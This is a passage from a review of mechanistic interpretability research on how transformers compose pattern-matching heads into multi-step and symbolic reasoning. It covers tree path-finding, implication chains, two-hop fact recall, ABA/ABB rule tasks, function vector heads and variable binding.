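A longer problem with forks requires the model to plan before it answers. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges as parent-child pairs, then the goal and the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. The model has six layers with one head each and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of all possible trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

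Take a small tree with the edges *A B*, *A C*, *C D*, *C E* and *E F*. The root is *A* and the goal is *F*. The model has to write *C* first, but nothing about *A* reveals that *C* is the right child and *B* the wrong one. Going backwards is easier, because every node has only one parent. In layer 1, the head records the parent at the position of each child. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the climb then proceeds one edge per layer:

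| Layer | What the last position looks for | What the head copies there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal | F |
| 2 | F as a child | its parent, E |
| 3 | E as a child | its parent, C |
| 4 | C as a child | its parent, A |

The climb has now reached the root, and the node found just before it, *C*, is the next step of the path.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the later layers *deduction heads*. These heads match on a token and copy its record of the preceding token, whereas an induction head matches on that record and copies the token. Both depend on an earlier head that links neighbouring tokens, and both work for any node label the model has learned. The deduction heads also use each other's results, forming the kind of chain that composition requires.

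The causal test is stricter than ordinary patching. If the head in layer 3 only writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has *C* in that place, even if the rest of the tree differs. The researchers swapped outputs in this way for every head, a method called *causal scrubbing*. On a scale where zero is random guessing and 100 per cent is the intact model, performance stayed close to 100 per cent for goals up to five edges away, so the model evidently did not need anything else the heads had written about the original tree.

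This method can climb at most five edges in six layers, because layer 1 is used for the records. But a path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions whose original content is no longer needed, such as commas, which the researchers call *register tokens*. If the last position holds the path from *P* down to the goal, and a register token holds the path from *M* down to *P*, the final layers can join the two. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from an internal state, recovered these partial paths with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 93 per cent. Replacing the register tokens' contents with those from another tree made no difference for goals up to four edges away, very little at five, and a large difference beyond that.

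Besides climbing the tree, the model has a fallback. For each edge in the list, the heads in the last two layers lower the child's logit and raise the parent's, ignoring edges that start at the current node. Most nodes inside the tree are both parents and children, so the two effects roughly cancel. Leaves are never parents, so their logits only fall. The logits of the current node's children don't fall, and they rise for those that have children of their own. So the fallback favours children that have children, which is a sensible guess when the goal is too far away. The last two heads thus do different jobs on short and long paths. With only one head per layer, the model could hardly have separated these jobs, so the sharing is little evidence of whether a larger model would.

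In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) repeated the experiment and found two features of the original data that might have helped the model. The original prompts gave each node one token as a parent and another as a child, and away from the main path, a child always had a higher number than its parent. A model trained without either feature reached 99.9 per cent and climbed backwards in the same way. They point out that if every layer doubled the length of the known paths, six layers would be enough for trees of depth 15. The limit of five edges therefore comes from the method the model learned, not from what six layers can do.

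### Chains of implications in written steps

A model that writes out its steps can put intermediate results in the text instead of in further layers. Maltoni and Ferrara studied this with a logic task. The prompt gives five implications and a query, for example *C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E | A>F*. The model writes the chain that starts from *A*, then a 1 if the query follows or a 0 if it does not. Their model has two layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers and about 144,000 parameters. It was trained on 3,072 of about 469 billion possible examples and solved nearly all of the 1,024 held-out problems.

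The model begins by copying *A* from the query. Its two heads then alternate between two operations:

- To complete a rule, the head in layer 1 copies *A* to the ">" that the model has just written. In the list of rules, it has also copied each left-hand letter to the position of the letter on the right. The head in layer 2 looks for the record of *A*, finds it at *B*, and copies *B*. This is an ordinary induction step.
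- To start the next rule, the head in layer 1 copies *B* to the comma that follows *A>B*. The head in layer 2 looks for a rule that begins with *B* and copies *B* again. This seems redundant, but the search presumably tells the model whether the chain continues, since the model writes blanks once no rule applies.

At the end, the last position holds *F*, copied from the query, and the head in layer 2 checks whether *F* appears on the right-hand side of any rule the model has written. If it does, the answer is 1.

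On 4,096 new examples, the layer 2 head gave over 99 per cent of its attention to the expected token, both when completing a rule and when starting the next one. Maltoni and Ferrara inspected the model but did not intervene in it. Their account is still fairly convincing, because a network with two heads has little room for a hidden alternative mechanism. But only about a fifth of their training runs converged within 250 epochs (passes over the data), and they analysed models that had converged.

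The same two heads carry out every step of the chain, whatever letters it contains. This is closer to running a procedure than what the tree model does, which is to climb the tree using a new head for each edge and stop when the layers run out. However, writing out steps only helps when the model can find each one by matching. On the tree task, a two-layer model reached 54 per cent when it had to write the path from root to leaf, which requires choosing the right branch before seeing where the branches lead. The same kind of model reached 99.7 per cent after two epochs when it wrote the path from leaf to root instead.

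*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that shallow transformers can learn both the goal-to-root and root-to-goal tasks if they write out enough steps. The root-to-goal task is split into two stages. Training leads some heads to follow the path and others to track the stage, which the models with one head per layer do not have enough heads to do.

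### Facts stored in the weights

In all these tasks, the prompt supplies the pairs. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, put the pairs in the training data instead, so the model has to recall them from its weights. For example, if the model has learned that Ann's boss is Ben and that Ben's birthplace is Rome, it must answer the question *Ann, boss, birthplace* with *Rome*, without writing *Ben* first.

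Their transformer has eight layers with twelve heads each. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the model on all 40,000 facts and on many two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of them. They left the other 5 per cent, the reserved facts, out of the two-hop training questions.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it correctly answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions, even those built from the 95 per cent of facts that were not reserved. Its accuracy on those questions approached 100 per cent only after about fifty times as much training, a delay known as *grokking*. Its accuracy on two-hop questions built from the reserved facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

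The circuit explains this difference. By layer 5, the lower layers have retrieved *Ben* and stored it at the position of *boss*, while *birthplace* remains at its own position. The upper layers combine the two to retrieve *Rome*. To test this, the researchers patched in states from runs with one token changed and counted how often the answer changed. The layer 5 state at *boss* had little effect when the model had just fitted its training data, but a much larger effect after grokking. Early on, the model had apparently memorised an answer to each complete question. If training includes nine two-hop questions for each fact, memorising requires storing ten items per fact, whereas the circuit needs at most two.

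A model can need two copies of a fact because its upper layers have no access to what the lower layers store. To recall Ben's birthplace as a second hop, the upper layers need their own copy of that fact, and training only leads them to store one if the fact occurs as a second hop. The reserved facts never occur that way in training. On questions built from these facts, Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 still contained the right intermediate entity. The model could do the first hop, but its upper layers had not stored the fact it needed for the second.

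Comparing two facts doesn't cause this problem. In another experiment, the model learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to identify which of two entities was younger. After grokking, it recalled both ages in the lower layers, each at its entity's position, and compared them in the upper layers. No fact had to be stored twice, so the model retrieved reserved facts from the same place as all the others and answered questions about them correctly. The comparison works on the two values no matter which entities they came from, as expected of a symbolic mechanism. It may still be less general than it looks, because with only 20 possible values, the upper layers could store all 400 combinations as a table.

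Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by making the first four layers share weights with the last four. The model then learned to answer two-hop questions about reserved facts, although more slowly than about other facts. In Chang and colleagues' terms, these questions lie outside the coverage of the training data, and sharing weights gives the model a shared operator. Ordinary language models do not share weights between layers, and *Hopping Too Late* (2024) finds that they also resolve the second hop in later layers than the first.

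He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, taught 2,000 new facts to trained models with shared weights, and the results make this remedy look weaker. A model with the two-hop circuit could use a new fact as the first hop right away. When it needed a new fact as the second hop, it found the right intermediate entity but failed to complete the answer. Shared weights therefore let a model use a fact in either place, but the model has to learn to do so for each batch of facts.

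They also found that the long delay can be avoided by using every reserved fact as both a first and a second hop in the training data. The circuit then formed within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million otherwise. On this view, the model learns the two-hop path early and spends the rest of training connecting the remaining facts to it.

A late rise in accuracy also doesn't prove that the model has the circuit. When the extra questions used the reserved facts only as second hops, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the logit lens did not show the intermediate entity in the middle layers. This alone is weak evidence, since the logit lens can miss states that don't resemble any word. But these models also failed to combine new facts with old ones, which suggests that they did work differently.

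### How far the training forced the result

Training a model on a multi-step task doesn't necessarily make it learn a chain of matches. In an early version of the implication task, prompts whose query did not follow contained one more distinct letter than the others. A two-layer model that gave only a yes or no answer learned the task by counting distinct letters, and Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in it. After they removed this clue, even a six-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained on 150,000 examples, memorised its training data and did no better than chance on new problems. The same happened with a yes-or-no version of the tree task, where accuracy fell from 80–90 per cent to 50–60 per cent once the numbering of the nodes no longer provided clues to the answer.

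The tree model succeeded because it had to give the whole path. The nodes nearest the goal are easy to predict, and the model learned these first, along with the shortest paths. It could then build on them to learn longer paths, as in the theoretical work on training from easy to hard problems. In the studies that found a chain, the researchers had usually blocked the shortcuts and given the model easier problems to start from. The prompts also contained little besides pairs, and matching and copying is the obvious way to handle those. Ordinary text is much less regular, and a language model trained on it may always be able to rely on shortcuts.

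These models are still the clearest cases of composition connecting pattern matching to symbolic reasoning. In the tree model especially, causal evidence shows heads that resemble induction heads passing results to one another. But none of these models also had to continue repeated text, as a language model does. If a language model uses separate heads for the two tasks, its multi-step reasoning is still made of matching steps, but the heads that continue repeated text contribute nothing to it. A model trained on a single task cannot show whether the heads are separate. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether large language models solve such problems with similar mechanisms.

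The tasks also fix the rule in advance. The tree model always looks for parents, and the implication model always reads from left to right, because training rewarded nothing else. In the ABA/ABB task, the rule changes from prompt to prompt, and a model can't represent which rule applies by chaining matches on names or letters.

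## How symbolic mechanisms appear during training

A model that follows changing rules needs an internal record of which rule currently applies. This record might develop from pattern matching the model learned earlier, replace it, or form independently. Studying a finished model can't show which of these happened. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head now, not that the ability developed because the head formed.

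### A model trained only on ABA and ABB

Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, only on ABA and ABB problems. Each prompt contains one complete example and the start of another, such as *lamp fox lamp moss drum*, which the model should continue with *moss*. The researchers drew new tokens for every prompt and used both rules equally often.

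Three heads in an early layer identify the rule. At the third word, they attend to the earlier copy of that word, which is the first word under ABA and the second under ABB. Their outputs are similar for all examples of the same rule, regardless of the words used. Yang and colleagues found heads like this in Llama3-70B and called them *symbol abstraction heads*, because they mark a token with its role (A or B) instead of its identity. Like an induction circuit, these heads start from a literal match between two identical words, but they output the word's role instead of the word itself.

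To test whether the answer depends on this role, Li and Webb swap it. They take the residual stream z at the third word, t\*, and average it in each layer ℓ over 1,000 prompts for each rule:

$$\hat e_{A,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ABA}}[z_{t^*,\ell}], \qquad \hat e_{B,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ABB}}[z_{t^*,\ell}]$$

Both sets of prompts contain the same words, so the averages differ only because of the rule. On a new ABA prompt, the researchers then subtract one average and add the other, in every layer at once:

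$$z_{t^*,\ell} \leftarrow z_{t^*,\ell} - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}$$

On an ABB prompt they do the reverse. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the answer that the opposite rule requires:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{prompts that switch to the opposite rule's answer}}{\text{prompts tested}}$$

In the example above, a flip would change *moss* to *drum*.

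### How the training data affects the flip rate

The flip rate was near zero with 200 different training examples and 100 per cent with 100,000 or more. The models trained on the fewest examples had memorised their training data and failed on new problems, so their low flip rates are unsurprising. Comparisons between models that did generalise are more informative. When a model first reached 95 per cent accuracy, its flip rate was zero with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5 per cent with 100, and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more.

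Training on ten rules instead of two raised the figure from 5 to 95 per cent. But the ten rules were also longer, with five-token patterns such as ABCBA, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rules.

Li and Webb also tied tokens to roles, so that some appeared only as A during training and others only as B. As the share of tied tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero. When every token is tied, the model can tell the third word's role from the word alone, without comparing it with the words before it. These models still did nearly perfectly on ordinary test problems. But when the researchers swapped the two groups of tokens at test time, models trained with 100 fully tied tokens failed, while models trained with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

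These experiments varied the data but not the architecture, so they are good evidence that diversity causes the change. Li and Webb suggest that diverse data makes shortcuts less useful. The number of possible examples supports this. With 50 tokens, there are only 4,900 complete examples (50 × 49 pairs under two rules), and a model could store the rule for each. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million. Li and Webb describe the early solution as relying on first-order statistics, which are associations with single tokens. But single tokens carry no information about the rule in the untied data, so a stored table of examples seems a more likely shortcut there. A low flip rate could also mean that the model stores the role somewhere other than the third word.

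The models with 50 or 100 tokens eventually switched to the role-based solution. With 50 tokens, the switch took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. The delay resembles the grokking in the two-hop models that had to recall facts from their weights.

But the role-based solution can also form without the early shortcut. Li and Webb trained a much smaller model, with two layers and two attention heads per layer, on the same 50 tokens. It learned more slowly, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when its accuracy converged. In the large model, accuracy and flip rate also rose together when the vocabulary had at least 500 tokens. So even when the shortcut came first, the role-based solution probably didn't grow out of it.

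### What a flip shows

A flip shows that the model's internal state affects its answer, not just that an experimenter can read the rule from that state. It is less clear whether the state is a variable. In every query, the fourth word has role A and the fifth has role B, so "answer with A" is the same instruction as "copy the fourth word". A simple switch between the two positions would be enough to produce a flip rate of 100 per cent.

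Li and Webb's experiments with other architectures make this reading more plausible. They removed features of attention one at a time, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed at 90 to 100 per cent. They then trained a network without attention, which passes all the words side by side through four feed-forward blocks. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms don't depend on the transformer's architecture. But this network has separate weights for each position in the prompt, so it could easily learn a switch between positions.

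The network has no attention heads, so induction heads, which are a type of attention head, can't have linked pattern matching to symbolic reasoning in its solution to this task. The network must still detect that the third word repeats an earlier one, which is matching in a broader sense.

In Llama, applying the rule involves two further groups of heads. Symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next, and *retrieval heads* turn that role back into a word. Li and Webb found neither in their transformers. The last position holds both query words in separate subspaces, and a rotation that depends on the rule moves the correct one into the subspace that determines the output. As evidence, they trained linear classifiers under one rule to tell whether the first query word is the answer, then tested them under the other rule. The classifiers' predictions matched the word's role in every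 case in the first five layers, and matched the correct answer from the eighth layer on. Since the first query word always has role A, this test also cannot distinguish role from position.

So the models learned to infer a rule independently of the words, but they applied it differently from Llama. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require more diverse rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this. Queries in which a role could occur at different positions would also help, because they would distinguish a variable from a position.

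Li and Webb's second task is closer to binding. After *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob*, the model must answer *tall*. A transformer trained on such prompts appears to give each pair an abstract identifier. When the researchers replaced the identifier at the final *Bob* with that of the first pair, the model answered *friendly*. The replacement switched the answer in this way on all test prompts, including ones with names the researchers hadn't used to estimate the identifiers. It did so less often with less diverse data, in 23 per cent of cases with a vocabulary of five tokens and 44 per cent with all tokens tied to roles.

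An ordinary induction head could also solve this task, because the final *Bob* repeats an earlier word. The identifier may be little more than a pointer to where the match was found, much like the alternative induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues noticed in GPT-2. This makes it hard to distinguish pattern matching from binding on this task.

*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and complete it. Although its title refers to large language models, the paper, like the other project, studies small models trained on artificial sequences. Neither project shows what happens when a model learns from ordinary text, where repeated phrases are common and induction heads form early.

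### Induction heads that become function vector heads

In models trained on ordinary text, some attention heads change from literal matching to something more abstract. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with *function vector heads* in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, a function vector head's output contains a compact representation of the task, "give the capital". Adding this output to the model's state during another prompt can make the model perform the task even if that prompt has no useful examples.

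To find these heads, the researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt p, so that its examples no longer show the task. They then replace the output of one head, a, with its average over intact prompts for that task, ā, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y increases:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt. A function vector is abstract because the same vector works for any country. But it represents a task and doesn't record which item fills which role, so it meets only part of the definition of a symbolic mechanism.

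Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function vector score in twelve models. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The scores were still related, since in most models the function vector heads had higher induction scores than roughly 90 per cent of all heads.

The way individual heads change during training helps explain this. Seven of the models belong to the Pythia family, whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training). In these models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became strong function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers never saw the opposite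 change. They looked at only eight intermediate checkpoints, so the timing is approximate.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, which replace them later in training because they work better for learning tasks from examples. Training would then connect the two mechanisms. But the conjecture doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. They also suggest an alternative, that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and a head's induction score falls as it adds the other mechanism. If so, heads with high function vector scores but low induction scores should contribute less to accuracy, but removing them greatly reduces it.

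It is also unclear how often induction heads change in general. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models with about a billion parameters each and finds that induction appears early and persists, but the heads responsible for it change during training, and even dominant heads lose the pattern. If many heads pass through a phase of induction, it is less remarkable that future function vector heads do too. Very small models may be more stable, since *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the induction heads of a model with 14 million parameters keep their function throughout training.

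### Which heads a finished model needs

Yin and Steinhardt also removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads in finished models and measured *few-shot accuracy*, which is how often a model gets a new case right after ten examples in the prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy, though less than removing function vector heads. But some of the removed heads scored highly as both kinds. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads did no more harm than removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of harm. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

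Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. On this measure, induction heads instead mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. So the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning seems to hold better for predicting later tokens than for learning a task from examples.

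In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found both patterns again in three models of up to 3 billion parameters. Two of the models reuse layers, one by copying blocks of layers during training and one by running the same block twice. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell further in these two models than in the standard one. How much a model relies on induction heads to learn tasks therefore depends partly on how it was built.

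The model that copies its layers grew from four layers to 36, and the copying makes it easy to trace which heads descend from which. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four layers. This shows that an early matching head can spread through a network. But the descendants are also induction heads, so it doesn't show matching turning into something more abstract.

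### Training with less incentive to copy

If function vector heads need induction heads as a first stage, suppressing induction during training should delay or weaken them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this with billion-parameter models in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Whenever a pair of tokens occurred for a second time, they excluded the prediction of the pair's second token from the training objective. The models still processed the repeated text, but training did not reward them for predicting it by copying. The exclusion covered 31.7 per cent of the training tokens.

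The method greatly reduced copying, and accuracy on repeated random tokens ended up 66 per cent lower than in a normally trained model. As a control, the researchers trained a model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random tokens with 93.5 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the normal model, while the model with suppressed copying reached 13.3 per cent.

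They then tested 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer rather than find it in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Average accuracy was 19.5 per cent with suppressed copying and 20.6 per cent with normal training. In some tasks, though, the right answer happened to appear in one of the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the model with suppressed copying scored 22.1 per cent and the normally trained model scored 15.1 per cent. Both models started to improve at about the same time. The model with suppressed copying still developed function vector heads and depended on them.

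This is strong evidence against the view that abstract in-context learning can't develop until many induction heads have formed. It doesn't show that matching is unnecessary, because one head still reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the normal model. Several other heads still attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, but lowered its probability. The training method suppressed copying more than matching, and function vector heads might need only matching. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, and the main results come from one training run per condition, though further runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

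Şahin and colleagues also found a hint that prefix-matching heads and function vector heads have a common origin. They inserted a layer's output from a partly trained model, which contained records of previous tokens, into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest matching heads at the end of training. Random starting weights may therefore make some heads more likely to become matching heads. If the same weights also make those heads more likely to become function vector heads, the two scores would be correlated even if neither mechanism depended on the other.

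Induction heads don't seem to need a precursor. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the training of a simplified two-layer transformer to 19 adjustable numbers, three of which make up an induction head. When they held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed just as well and slightly faster. Nobody appears to have isolated a symbolic mechanism in this way. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* adds that when several circuits could solve a task, the starting weights decide which one the model learns, so a mechanism that appears first may just have been favored by those weights.

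### A shortcut that stays in use

A model can also keep an early method after it learns a later one. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs. Each program has 16 lines that assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and a final line that names the variable whose value the model must give. For example, after *b = 8*, *q = b* and *z = q*, the value of *z* is 8. The model has to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore the program's other chains.

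For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12 per cent. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the model began using two shortcuts. It answered with the digit in the second line if there was one, and otherwise with the digit in the first line. These shortcuts often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. A second jump began after about 14,000 steps, and accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9 per cent for chains of every length.

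To see how the finished model does this, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched the resulting states into the original run. When the shortcuts don't apply, the digit moves along the chain to the *b* on the right-hand side of *q = b*, then to the *q* in *z = q*, and finally to the end of the prompt. At each step, the model in effect matches a variable's name with an earlier assignment and copies its value, which looks like composition. One head in the ninth layer took part in both the second and third steps, so the model doesn't use completely separate heads for each hop. In four-hop programs, the researchers couldn't trace the digit past the second assignment, so their account of the longest chains is incomplete.

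The model also keeps digits and variable names in different subspaces. When Wu and colleagues swapped only the ten directions that carried the digit, the answer changed as predicted in 92 per cent of cases. Swapping the 26 directions for the name changed it as predicted in 87 per cent. This is better evidence of variables than the flip rate, because an experimenter can change a value separately from its name.

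The first-line shortcut remained active throughout training, but the second-line shortcut disappeared. If the answer is in the first line, the finished model still sends the digit almost directly to the end of the prompt, and patching this route changes the answer more than 80 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model builds its general mechanism on top of its early heuristics and overrides them when necessary.

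The patching results show that the two methods coexist, but not that the second needed the first to develop. The shortcut copies from a fixed line without looking for a match, so it isn't pattern matching. An experimenter could test for dependence by training a model on programs whose first two lines never contain the answer. If the model learned to follow chains just as quickly, the shortcut was only an earlier solution to the easy cases.

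### Order and descent

All three projects found cases where a more general method followed a simpler one, but what happened to the simpler method varied. In Li and Webb's models, the role-based solution came to determine the answer. In the Pythia models, some heads changed their function. Wu and colleagues' model kept one shortcut and dropped another. Only the change that Yin and Steinhardt describe starts from induction heads, and it leads to representations of tasks rather than variables.

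None of the three tested whether the later mechanism needed the earlier one. The best evidence comes from the small model that skipped the shortcut and the models trained with less copying, and it suggests that the earlier mechanism is often unnecessary. A weaker connection is still plausible, in which training reuses heads that already match tokens because they are a convenient starting point. This would explain the Pythia results without requiring induction as a stage.

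Other abstract heads may not develop the way function vector heads do. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies heads that infer an unstated "+1" from examples of off-by-one addition, and none of them are function vector heads. Symbolic induction heads could develop differently from both.

No published study appears to have followed symbolic induction heads through the training of a large language model. The closest is *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), which tracks heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole words or concepts across the checkpoints of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The second kind is more abstract, but it still works on content rather than roles. Both models' checkpoints are public, so researchers could run Yang and colleagues' patching test on each checkpoint and compare the results with the same heads' prefix-matching scores from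 earlier in training. This would work only if the finished models solve ABA and ABB problems well enough to have symbolic induction heads.

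## Attention heads that work on abstract variables in pretrained models

The most detailed evidence for a symbolic mechanism in a pretrained language model comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solves the ABA/ABB task. They call the model Llama3-70B in the first version of the study and Llama-3.1 70B in the extended one. They also asked whether the heads involved are ordinary induction heads. For the most part they seem not to be, but the two kinds of head could still be connected.

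### From words to roles and back

The prompts in this task separate words with a caret and examples with a line break. For example, the model reads *lamp ^ fox ^ lamp*, then *river ^ coat ^ river*, then *moss ^ drum ^*, and it must produce *moss* at the final caret. Yang and colleagues proposed that it does this in three stages:

| Heads | Layers | Where they write | What they attend to | What they write |
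|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | early | the third word of each complete example | the first word under ABA, the second under ABB | the role of the third word |
| Symbolic induction heads | middle | the final caret | the third words of the complete examples | the role that comes next |
| Retrieval heads | late | the final caret | *moss* under ABA, *drum* under ABB | that word |

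The idea for the first stage came from the *abstractor*, a modified transformer in which attention compares words but passes on learned labels that don't depend on those words. A symbol abstraction head would get a similar result by copying the matching word's position in its example, but not the word itself. Role A then means "the word that came first in this example".

In our prompt, the *lamp* and *river* in third place both receive role A. At the final caret, the symbolic induction heads attend to these two words and copy role A. The retrieval heads then attend to the word with role A in the unfinished example and copy *moss*. This last step works only if the model has already bound *moss* to role A. Yang and colleagues assumed this binding, citing earlier work on how models bind attributes to entities, but did not test it.

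### Separating the role from the word

The main evidence comes from patching, with two pairs of prompts designed so that a role and a word have opposite effects. In the first pair, one prompt follows ABA and the other ABB, but the correct answer to both is *moss*. In the second pair, both prompts follow ABA, but one ends in *moss drum* and the other in *drum moss*, so the rule is the same and the answers differ. Copying a head's output from the second prompt of a pair into the first should have these results:

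| Pair of prompts | If the head carries a role | If the head carries a word |
|---|---|---|
| Different rule, same answer | the answer shifts to *drum* | no change |
| Same rule, different answer | no change | the answer shifts to *drum* |

Yang and colleagues patched the first pair at the third word of each example to find symbol abstraction heads, and at the final caret to find symbolic induction heads. They patched the second pair at the final caret to find retrieval heads. The model has 5,120 attention heads, so some would score above zero by chance. The researchers therefore set the threshold so that the probability of even one head passing by chance was less than 5 per cent.

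Relatively few heads passed, and they appeared in the predicted order. Patching affected the role in early layers at the third words, then in middle layers at the final caret. It affected the word in later layers, also at the final caret. A head's score on one test only weakly predicted its score on the others, so the three stages seem to use mostly different heads.

Yang and colleagues describe these heads as causally sufficient, which is a little strong because the score measures how far a patch shifts the gap between two logits, and a head can shift that gap without changing the model's answer. Li and Webb's flip rate is stricter in this respect, but they changed the whole residual stream at the third word instead of a single head.

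### What the heads match on

The attention patterns fit the table above, and they were sharper in the second example than in the first. To find out what the heads' outputs encode, the researchers compared each group's outputs across prompts. If the outputs encode roles, two prompts with the same role should produce similar outputs even when they share no words. If they encode words, the same word should produce similar outputs whatever its role. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.69 with the pattern expected for roles and at 0.03 with the pattern expected for words. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.24. Retrieval heads correlated more strongly with the pattern for words (0.35) than with the pattern for roles (0.11).

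As expected, when Yang and colleagues ablated the heads in any one group, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to ablate almost all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to do as much damage. So the model needs the high-scoring heads for the task, though it may also need them for many other tasks.

An induction head finds its target by what came just before it. If symbolic induction heads worked the same way on roles, their queries and keys should represent the preceding role. ABA and ABB can't test this, so Yang and colleagues used the four-word rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The queries and keys correlated at only 0.33 and 0.29 with the pattern for the preceding role, but at 0.63 and 0.73 with the pattern for position within the example. The heads seem to attend to the corresponding position in earlier examples and copy the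 role there.

This makes it less likely that symbolic induction heads are literal induction heads receiving more abstract input, which is how Olsson and colleagues explained fuzzy matching. The parallel with induction is fairly loose, and the paper defines "induction" broadly enough to cover both. Looking up a position is also more flexible in one way, because it can handle patterns that depend on more than the preceding item.

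It also has the same problem as Li and Webb's flips. Role A always belongs to the first word of the unfinished example, so instead of a variable, the heads could be passing on an instruction to copy from a position. Such an instruction would still be independent of content, which is an important part of being symbolic.

### Other models and other analogies

The first version of the study covered only Llama3-70B. The extended version covers 13 models from four families, with 124 million to 72 billion parameters. Given ten examples, the nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models solved the task almost perfectly, and all of them had the three groups of heads in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval, but very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

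This fits the view that models need symbol abstraction heads to solve the task. Size alone can't explain why GPT-2 lacks them, because Li and Webb found such heads in a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small that they trained only on this task.

ABA and ABB are both rules about whether two words are identical, so a mechanism for them might not extend to other relations. The extended version adds two kinds of analogy to test this. In the letter task, either the last letter of a group moves one place forward in the alphabet, so that *i j k* becomes *i j l*, or the first letter moves one place back, so that *j k l* becomes *i k l*. Llama-3.1 70B got 99.2 per cent of the forward problems right and 82 per cent of the backward ones. The verbal task was to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms. The model ranked the right answer above the answer for the opposite relation in 77 per cent of synonym problems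 and 88.4 per cent of antonym problems. Patching showed the same three stages in both tasks.

Copying can't finish a letter problem, because the changed letter may not appear in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers had most of their effect in layers after the retrieval heads. The attention heads probably retrieve the original letter first, and the feed-forward layers then turn it into its neighbour, which would be a simple case of exchange. The only evidence for this is the order of the layers, though. A better test would change the retrieved letter and check whether the feed-forward layers produced the new letter's neighbour.

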